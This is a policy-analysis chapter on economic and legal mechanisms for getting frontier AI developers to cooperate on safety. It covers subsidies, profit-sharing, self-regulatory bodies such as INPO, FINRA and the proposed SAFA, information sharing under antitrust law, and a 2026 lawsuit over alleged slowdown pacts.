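In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues that American politicians are more likely to accept rewards than new restrictions. Among other measures, he proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the one that encouraged drug companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. The credit is meant to influence which team gets the next engineers or chips; he doesn't think AI companies are short of money. He says that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

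Much of the credit could pay for work that companies would do anyway. If a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $110 million, the government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra research. A 20% credit on only the increase would cost $2 million.

Safety research can also be hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable. Arbel recognises this and would require audits, but he thinks it would be irrational for companies to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. However, a developer could collect the credit just by calling its existing work on reliability "safety research", without reassigning any engineers, and could then use the money to race its competitors.

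Arbel also suggests a tax credit for customers who buy certified AI services, perhaps 10% of the price. The credit would reach foreign developers that want American customers, much as credits for efficient appliances led Korean manufacturers to redesign their products. It would reward every certified developer in proportion to its sales, including those that already met the standard. A lower price would also increase demand for AI and give developers more money to spend on the next model. If certification were lax, the credit would subsidise careless developers too.

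A third proposal, an "AI Safety Charter", would give developers with good safety records priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data. Priority in purchasing costs taxpayers less than a subsidy, provided the preferred model is as good as its rivals. This priority would not attract Chinese developers, which are unlikely to win American government contracts. Governments also buy AI for reasons that compete with safety, and a department with large contracts to award can use them to press for fewer restrictions as well as more. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of War fell out over limits the company wanted to keep on military uses of its models.

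Arbel would add public honours such as a presidential medal for safety research. As evidence that recognition works, he cites a federal scheme that recognises workplaces with good safety practices, whose injury rates are about 50% below the industry average. But workplaces that were already safe may be the most likely to apply, so the comparison does not show how much the scheme improved safety. A medal would at least be a cheap way to reward developers that needed no persuading, without giving them extra chips.

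### Early access and shared profits

In April 2026, Anthropic began offering selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally. The programme, Project Glasswing, lets these organisations look for flaws in important software before attackers can find them with similar models. Early partners included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

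This is a club good, but partners qualify for it by maintaining or defending important software, not by joining a safety regime. A regime could give members that accepted inspections early access to one another's restricted models, which they could use to test their own security. It could withdraw that access from a member that broke the rules, just as a supplier can cut off reactor fuel.

Early access would be most useful to developers without an equally capable model, so it might attract smaller companies but not the leaders. A careless developer might join mainly to study a rival's model, or to copy it by training on its answers. Limiting members to supervised security work would reduce this risk. Shared computing power would be harder to restrict to safety work. It could also bring a weaker developer closer to the leader, and in Armstrong's model a leader with a close rival takes fewer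 safety precautions.

Sharing profits could make winning the race less important. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", which commits companies in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. The money was meant to benefit humanity broadly, but rivals could also agree to share it with one another.

Suppose that in the earlier two-developer race for a prize of 100, with a disaster risk of 0.2, the winner must give the loser 35.

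| One developer's choice | Careful rival, no sharing | Careful rival, sharing | Careless rival, no sharing | Careless rival, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 50 | 50 | 16 | 32.8 |
| Cuts corners | 64 | 47.2 | 32 | 32 |

If the winner gives up slightly more than a third of the prize, each developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does. The money stays among the developers, so nobody else has to pay.

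The developers would have to agree early, because a company that already thought it had an 80% chance of winning would lower its expected income from 80 to 59 by signing. A weak developer would be eager to sign because its expected income would rise, but it might invest less once it was sure of a share. Competition law could also block the agreement, since customers would have reason to worry about rivals that divide their profits.

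### A matchmaker that charges for cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) proposes an intermediary that would fund safety research from the profits of cooperation. The intermediary would pair developers that could help each other, for example by sharing computing power, data or designs. Each deal would make both companies more valuable, and each would pay part of the intermediary's fee. The intermediary would spend almost all of the fee on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

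The difficulty is that each deal also brings powerful AI closer and leaves less time to make it safe. The fee is therefore a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges people for the harm their actions do to others. Kapelko sets it, with slightly changed symbols, at:

*r* = *λe*<sup>−*λT*</sup> × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*

Here *T* is the number of years of safety research before release, and *λ* is the rate at which research makes AI safer. The chance of a safe release is 1 − *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>, so the first part of the formula is how much that chance falls for each year lost. *D* is the damage from an unsafe release. The last part is the estimated time a deal saves, summed over both companies. A deal multiplies the companies' value by *k*, and their value normally grows at a rate of *μ* a year.

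Suppose two developers are worth 500 billion dollars each, and a deal would make each 5% more valuable, for a joint gain of 50 billion. If *λ* is 0.2, *T* is five years and *μ* is 0.5, the formula gives a saving of 0.2 years and an increase of about 1.5 percentage points in the chance of disaster. With *D* at 1 trillion dollars, the fee is about 15 billion, which leaves the developers with about 35 billion.

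The developers use the matchmaker if the fee is less than the gain from the deal and less than the cost of arranging it themselves. Kapelko expects both conditions to hold easily for large companies, because rivals that deal directly have to reveal secrets, agree on who owns the results and monitor each other. But the example depends heavily on the figures. If they could arrange the deal themselves for 5 billion, the developers would not pay the 15 billion fee. If *D* were above 3.4 trillion, the fee would exceed the gain and there would be no deal. That would prevent a dangerous speed-up, but it would leave the research fund without money when the danger was greatest.

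Two developers that had met through the matchmaker might make their next deal privately to avoid the fee. Kapelko would exclude such developers from future deals. In the example, a developer would save about 7 billion by avoiding its half of one fee and lose about 18 billion for each later deal it missed. With one deal a year, exclusion would deter a developer that thought the deals had more than about a 30% chance of continuing each year. The other developers would also have to refuse to deal with it privately.

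Kapelko's main result concerns the "Suicide Region", a term from an earlier model for the range of circumstances in which developers release AI even though they expect the damage to outweigh the benefits. A disaster harms a developer whether it or its rival is responsible, so fear of disaster does not make the developer less eager to be first. As the research fund grows, AI becomes safer and the region shrinks. Kapelko proves that the region eventually disappears, although doubling the number of deals makes this happen only about 1.4 times as fast if safety research starts from a low level.

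The proof assumes a steady flow of deals, and research that reliably makes AI safer without making it much more capable. If too much of the research also improves capabilities, extra deals bring the danger forward faster than they reduce it, and enlarging the fund doesn't help. Kapelko would finance only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, but he acknowledges that there is no agreed way to tell which projects qualify in some important kinds of safety research. The fee also depends on *D* and *λ*, and no one knows the right values for them.

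Even a perfectly calculated fee only pays for a speed-up that the matchmaker itself causes. If, as Kapelko assumes, rivals rarely cooperate without help, most of the deals would not happen without the matchmaker. Collecting 15 billion dollars offsets 15 billion dollars of expected damage only if the research it funds prevents at least that much. A government that taxed developers to fund the same research would avoid the speed-up, but it would need the power to tax them. The voluntary scheme is designed to work without that power.

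The matchmaker would probably not reward developers for cooperation they had already planned, because developers that could easily make a deal would do so without its help. It would be less effective at keeping out developers that wanted to use membership to look responsible. A member has to pay its fees, but it doesn't have to test its models or delay a release, so it could advertise its contribution to safety research while neglecting the safety of its own products. Kapelko also expects export controls to prevent deals between American and Chinese developers, so the fund could grow while the race between the two countries continued.

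## Industry bodies that police their own members

A developer that pays into a research fund may still neglect the safety of its own products. An industry body can address this directly by writing rules, inspecting its members and punishing those that fall short. Economists call this self-regulation. Rival companies attempt it mainly because they share a reputation and fear that governments will otherwise write stricter rules.

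### Shared reputations and the threat of law

When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, a careful company has a selfish reason to want higher standards at its rivals. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and every American company that ran a reactor soon faced new rules and a more hostile public. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress later made factories across the United States disclose their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had any connection to Bhopal.

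The threat of law gives companies another reason to cooperate, but it doesn't stop free riding. Suppose a law would cost each of four developers 40 million dollars and has a 50% chance of passing. Joining a voluntary scheme costs 10 million, and the scheme makes politicians less eager to act. The table shows each developer's expected cost in millions of dollars.

| Who joins | Chance of a law | Cost to a member | Cost to an outsider |
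|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | – | 20 |
| Three developers | 20% | 18 | 8 |
| All four | 10% | 14 | – |

All four developers prefer the scheme to no scheme, but the fourth pays 8 million by staying out and 14 million by joining. Avoiding the law is a public good for the industry, because developers that stay out of the scheme benefit too. The threat of a law works better if legislators make clear that they will act unless every important developer joins. If one refusal returned the chance of a law to 50%, the fourth developer would pay 20 million by refusing, more than the 14 million it would pay by joining, so it would join.

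A scheme may also attract mainly the members whose participation helps least. This is called adverse selection, and it also occurs when people buy health insurance because they expect to fall ill. Full legal immunity had this effect in the earlier certification example. A scheme's badge can have the same effect if nobody inspects the members, because the badge is worth most to a company with a poor record.

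If inspections forced careless members to make expensive improvements, membership would be evidence of good practice, and careful companies might start to want it. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four American trade-association schemes in 2003 and concluded that such schemes tend to attract heavier polluters unless they have explicit sanctions. However, a strict voluntary scheme may protect its reputation by leaving out the companies that most need to improve.

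### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention, launched Responsible Care in the United States in 1988. Companies had to take part to stay in the association. They promised to follow codes on issues such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning, but they assessed their own progress. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it did not publicly expel anyone for this in the early years.

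Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions data that American factories had to disclose after Bhopal, covering more than 3,000 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit. They then compared each facility's emissions with that estimate and checked whether members' facilities improved faster than others.

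Members tended to pollute more than similar companies outside the programme and improved more slowly, even though dirtier factories usually have more easy cuts to make. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. However, companies reported their own emissions, so members would also appear to improve more slowly if the programme made them report more honestly.

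Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members between 1988 and 2001. In a 2013 paper, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion paper, with data to 2005, they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys a company's own factory, while its neighbours bear much of the harm from routine pollution. A similar AI body might be better at preventing accidents inside developers' own systems than at preventing harm to other people.

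The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring outside certification in the 2000s. The pollution study ended before that change, and the accident study ended while members were first adopting it, so neither can show whether certification helped. The Council reports falling emissions and injuries among its members, but the figures do not show how the same companies would have performed outside the programme. Auditors certify a company's management system, which is easier to check than whether the system prevents harm.

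Responsible Care may have protected the chemical industry's reputation. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in 2008 that, after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies' share prices less than before. If membership protects companies' share prices when rivals have accidents, they have less reason to insist that those rivals improve.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

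American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, and all of them joined. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to all its members' chief executives at a yearly meeting. Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main study of INPO, thought embarrassment before peers was a powerful sanction. A poor rating can also raise an operator's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer for damage to members' own plants considers the ratings when it sets them. The insurer also requires INPO membership. Operators separately share liability for harm to the public.

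Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of private pressure. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board a harsh assessment of the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect after the government closed the plant.

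The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with similar non-members. Peer inspection also missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

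AI developers would find INPO's methods harder to copy. Most nuclear utilities were local monopolies in INPO's early years, so they did not risk losing customers when engineers from other utilities inspected their plants. Each operator also needed a government licence, which the regulator could suspend.

### FINRA and compulsory membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members, oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. Until 1983, a firm could stay out of FINRA's predecessor and have the SEC regulate it directly. Congress then removed this option, so almost any firm that trades securities for the public must now join FINRA.

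FINRA's staff examine firms at least every few years and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion normally puts a firm out of business, which makes it a far stronger threat than removal from a trade association. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not expel the brokerage firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

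Compulsory membership ensures that firms join but not that they comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, complained that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved a new "restricted" label for high-risk brokers, but FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG is not a neutral critic, since it advises law firms in securities disputes.

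Independent research also suggests that FINRA tolerates many offenders. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. However, these records are public partly because of FINRA, and nobody knows how advisers would have behaved without it.

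| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Condition of belonging to the trade association | All operators joined; their insurer requires it | Required by law |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, then outside certification | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | FINRA's own staff |
| Sanction | Expulsion, little used | Peer pressure and higher premiums | Fines, suspension and loss of the business |
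| Result | More pollution than similar plants, but fewer accidents | Far fewer automatic shutdowns, for several possible reasons | Nearly complete coverage, but many repeat offenders |

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan for SAFA grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He suggested a body like FINRA that the government would oversee and the industry would mostly fund. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

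Under Hassabis's proposal, a developer would count as a "Frontier Lab" if its model passed certain benchmarks, regardless of its country or whether it published the model. At first, it would volunteer its models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that developers could not see in advance. It could also coordinate a slowdown, though such an agreement between competitors might expose them to antitrust claims.

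OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on this idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. They said that the planners were also considering whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some planners reportedly doubted that it had enough resources.

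The same sources named possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both have relevant expertise, but SAFA would need conflict-of-interest rules because it would accredit auditors like METR and set standards for OpenAI.

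The proposal and the plan differ on government oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies originally wanted this oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The companies had not said what enforcement powers SAFA would have, and 李 adds that they had not settled how membership would work. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have announced a launch.

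SAFA is therefore modeled on FINRA but lacks the two features that give FINRA its power: compulsory membership and a government supervisor. Its planned design is closer to Responsible Care with outside auditors. It could expel a member, but the threat would be weak unless membership became valuable.

Meta seems unlikely to join SAFA soon. In September, Mark Zuckerberg responded to calls for a joint slowdown by arguing that developers already have reason to be safe, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. He said this more than a week before The Information described SAFA, so he was not refusing to join that body. But ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes him as also opposed to industry-wide coordination on safety standards. In August, he had raised concerns about a national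 AI regulator in a call to Trump, according to a Politico report cited in Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026).

Zuckerberg does accept looser outside scrutiny. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him calling independent evaluators "industry best practice". Meta also signed the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, whereas SAFA could refuse to accredit lenient auditors.

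### The bills behind the voluntary body

The FRONTIER Act, one of two federal proposals that could replace or strengthen voluntary standards, would require yearly outside audits of the largest developers. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would override only weaker state laws.

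The other is a draft bill that Anthropic has privately shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require large developers to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report any imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill.

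The draft would let the government stop a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This seems weaker than what Amodei wanted in July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which was a federal agency that could block a release immediately. The draft would also override some state laws.

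The threat of legislation has probably grown since the three companies began planning SAFA. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on more than half of voters. But supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. So a developer that hopes to escape regulation still has some reason to wait.

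### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters see SAFA as a way to begin before Congress is ready. Its standards and auditors could be tried out before a law required them, and Hassabis's original proposal included compulsory testing. The founders are also asking for legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws in the meantime. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the right model but thinks a similar body may be the most that the Trump administration will accept.

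Not all supporters of Hassabis's idea want it to lead to regulation, though. Kahn reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, saw merit in it because he thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Constantin describes a pattern in which Washington plans binding reviews, then makes them voluntary after contact with the industry. The founders' support for a law also does not show how strict a law they would accept, since a company can campaign for weak national rules to avoid strong state ones.

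Critics also worry about competition. In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he objected only to who would write the guardrails, not to having them, and Cohere's signing of the Paris Call two months later supports this. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most small companies. The danger is greater for a company that has just built its first frontier model, because it would have to pass tests that its established rivals helped to design. Giving such companies seats on SAFA's board would help, as would letting them appeal to somebody outside the industry.

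Whether SAFA would benefit the public depends partly on how much it reduces the chance of a law. Suppose a law would prevent 100 units of harm, and a voluntary body would prevent 30 if no law passed. With the 50% chance of a law from the earlier example and no voluntary body, the public could expect to avoid 50 units of harm. If the body cut that chance to 10%, the public could expect to avoid only 37. If the chance stayed at 50%, the expected total would rise to 65. The public would gain as long as the chance of a law stayed above about 29%.

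To reduce this danger, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who leads the safety non-profit LawZero, wants a precise plan for making the voluntary rules mandatory, along with independent audits, according to Kahn. He also understands the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, Kahn reports. SAFA's founders could set a date for the switch in its charter and commit to supporting the necessary law. But only Congress can pass that law, and the companies could still lobby for a delay when the date came.

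## Sharing safety information with competitors under antitrust law

A body such as SAFA can write useful rules only if its members tell it what has gone wrong. Suppose a developer discovers that a series of questions gets its AI model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The same questions may well work on its rivals' models. If the developer warns them, they can fix the flaw without paying for the research, and they learn where its model is weak. Customers may worry if the news gets out. A record of the warning could later help a regulator or plaintiff prove that the developer knew about the danger. Its lawyers may also object to the conversation because agreements between competitors draw antitrust scrutiny.

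### Does sharing raise or lower security?

In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled a similar decision for companies protecting their computer systems. In their model, a company without access to others' information spends on security until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of losses. Each company spends less when they share information, because it also benefits from what the others have learned.

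For example, suppose two developers each expect losses, in millions of dollars, of 100 divided by their units of protection. A developer gets one unit for each million it spends. If its rival shares, it also gets half a unit for each million the rival spends. A developer on its own spends 10 and loses 10, for a total cost of 20. If both share, each spends about 6.7 and gets the remaining 3.3 units from its rival. Both are as secure as before, but each one's total cost falls to 16.7.

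However, each developer would like the other to do the sharing. The table shows one developer's total cost, assuming that each sees whether the other is sharing before deciding how much to spend.

| One developer's choice | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 16.7 | 20 |
| Withholds | 15 | 20 |

If one developer withholds, its rival spends the full 10, and the withholder gets half the benefit. Sharing never lowers a developer's own cost, so even a small legal bill or a little embarrassment makes withholding the better choice, whether or not its rival shares. Gordon and colleagues predict this free riding unless something rewards companies for sharing.

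Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2005. In their model, two competing companies choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Better security attracts customers, and sharing and spending reinforce each other. Suppose a developer pays *x*² for *x* points of security and customers pay 20 for each point. It profits most by buying 10 points for 100. If shared warnings help it aim its defences better, so that customers pay 24 for each point, it profits most by buying 12 points for 144.

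Sharing therefore lowers a company's spending when a rival's information replaces work the company would have done itself, as a finished test result does. It can raise spending when the information makes that work more valuable, as news of an unfamiliar attack method may. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that sharing is worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes, as AI assistants often are. But part of the gain in their model comes from higher prices, which would interest a competition authority.

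### How aviation collects confessions

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

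The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details, then publishes warnings and a searchable database.

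Pilots also benefit from reporting, because the FAA will usually not fine them or suspend their licences for a violation they report within ten days. This protection excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years can't use it. These limits reduce the risk that pilots will take less care because they can file a report.

NASA has received about two million aviation safety reports since 1976. The reports are useful for finding hazards, but not for estimating how common they are, because reporting is voluntary. No one can separate the reporting system's effect on accidents from the effects of better aircraft, training and air traffic control.

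AI developers could fairly easily copy aviation's use of a neutral collector for safety reports. Keeping the reports anonymous would be harder, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. If only one company trains its models in a certain way, a report that mentions the method identifies the company. The collector could leave out the method and publish only the general lesson, but engineers at other companies might then be unable to apply it. Immunity would also need a different design. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but an AI developer may be more afraid of private lawsuits, which a regulator can't waive.

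### How banks share warnings

American financial companies founded the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, after President Clinton called on industries that run critical infrastructure to exchange warnings about attacks. Members pay fees that depend on their size. They can submit information anonymously, and a colour label indicates how widely recipients may pass it on.

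The centre had 68 members in 2004, most of them large firms, and more than 4,000 a decade later. When attackers overwhelmed the websites of major American banks with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the banks used the centre to exchange details of the attacks, which helped banks that were attacked later. But membership figures don't show how much each member contributes. A small bank can pay its fee and do little except read other banks' warnings.

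Banks can usually share warnings about criminals without admitting a mistake, just as developers can when they warn one another about copiers. Banks share these warnings voluntarily, but since 2022 American banks have had to notify their regulators of serious incidents within 36 hours. An AI regime could likewise keep warnings about attackers voluntary and require developers to report their worst failures to the government.

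### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about three subjects: flaws in AI models, such as ways to get around their safeguards; threats, including attempts to break into models or misuse them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping people make biological weapons.

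The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Start-ups and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are not members. The Forum has released little about how members use the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged or whether any were about a member's own mistakes.

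The best evidence of how antitrust law affects sharing concerns adversarial distillation, a way of copying models that the Forum's members already warn one another about. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" because of antitrust law, discussing how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. He also said that distillation had helped to narrow American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

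Countering distillation might require developers to coordinate releases as well as share information. A developer can make copying harder by initially restricting a new model to trusted customers, but this achieves little if a rival sells an equally capable model to everyone. Each developer needs to know that the others will restrict their models too, as in the version of the four-developer example where all must act, but agreeing to do so could be illegal.

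Antitrust may not be the only obstacle. A Just Security article calls antitrust a central factor but concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. The article comes from people who developed an earlier proposal for an exemption and whose institute supports the current bill. In a regulatory comment, the International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models, a restriction that might reflect antitrust concerns. But rivals also have commercial reasons to withhold unreleased models from each other, and a company that doesn't want to share can use legal risk as an excuse.

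### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anyone who loses money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss, and a court can make any one of the companies involved pay the whole amount.

Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $240 a year for AI services, and a court decides that an illegal slowdown made a year's subscriptions worth 10% less. The loss is $240 million, and the award is three times that, $720 million. If a developer sees a 5% chance of paying the full award, it should count the risk as a $36 million cost. An honest member made only $28 million before penalties in the earlier example, so the legal risk alone could keep it out of a regime.

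Courts judge agreements in two main ways. Some are illegal *per se*, so courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, unless the restriction is a reasonable part of a genuine joint project. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

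The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* made safety a weak defence for limiting competition. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so companies can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

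The usual argument for a joint AI slowdown is very similar. In Han's and Armstrong's models, competition makes developers careless. A court applying the 1978 decision probably could not accept this as a reason to let them cooperate, though an economist might. Whether the danger was real would make little difference. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against a boycott by lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington and wanted higher fees, although better pay might have improved their clients' defence.

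Safety can still count in an agreement's favour when it helps the market work. For example, a common test lets customers compare models, and a shared warning lets every developer sell a more secure product. The legal risk therefore depends on what developers agree to do.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange reports of flaws and attacks | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Discussing prices, customers or release plans |
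| Adopt common tests and standards | Rule of reason | Using the standard to keep out a rival |
| Delay releases or limit training together | Possibly illegal *per se* | Having no joint project that needs the limit |

Sharing information about security carries the least antitrust risk. In 2000, the Justice Department told an electricity research institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share information about cyberattacks, provided they excluded prices and purchasing. In 2014, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of this kind.

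Standards are more dangerous because whoever writes one can use it against competitors. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association was to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit, who said that plastic was a fire hazard, and their allies paid for 230 people to join the association and attend the vote. The proposal lost by four votes. A jury found one of the steel conduit makers, Allied Tube, liable under antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give it immunity.

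*The "Safety" Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, argues that the safety thresholds AI developers help to set pose the same danger. It adds that a court can condemn such an arrangement without finding that the companies' safety concerns are insincere. But this doesn't make every common threshold a cartel.

An agreement to slow down is the riskiest of the three. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat it as a limit on output. The firm says a promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend. Under that promise, however, the companies would still be racing each other.

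Companies can use cooperation on safety to delay improvements. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution-control equipment. It alleged that they had agreed that none would install it before the others. The companies settled without a trial, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. AI developers that agree to release a safety feature only when all of them are ready could face the same accusation.

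### The lawsuit over pacing

Amodei published his proposal for pacing AI development on 12 September 2026. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and they want an injunction and triple damages. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

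The case relies on executives' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The day after that reply, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

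If that argument succeeds, developers will have a reason not to discuss antitrust law in public. An executive who asks for permission would give future plaintiffs evidence unless the company waited for an answer.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Competitors can praise the same idea without agreeing to act on it, and the only specific commitment Anthropic and OpenAI had made was to let in outside evaluators, which need not delay anything. The plaintiffs may also find it hard to show that subscribers lost money, since nobody can observe how good the products would have been without the alleged agreement.

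According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint traces the coordination to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July. This seems to be one of the complaint's weaker points, because the statement asked the American government to act. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors that jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Developers therefore face much less legal risk if they ask Congress to slow them all down than if they agree among themselves to slow down.

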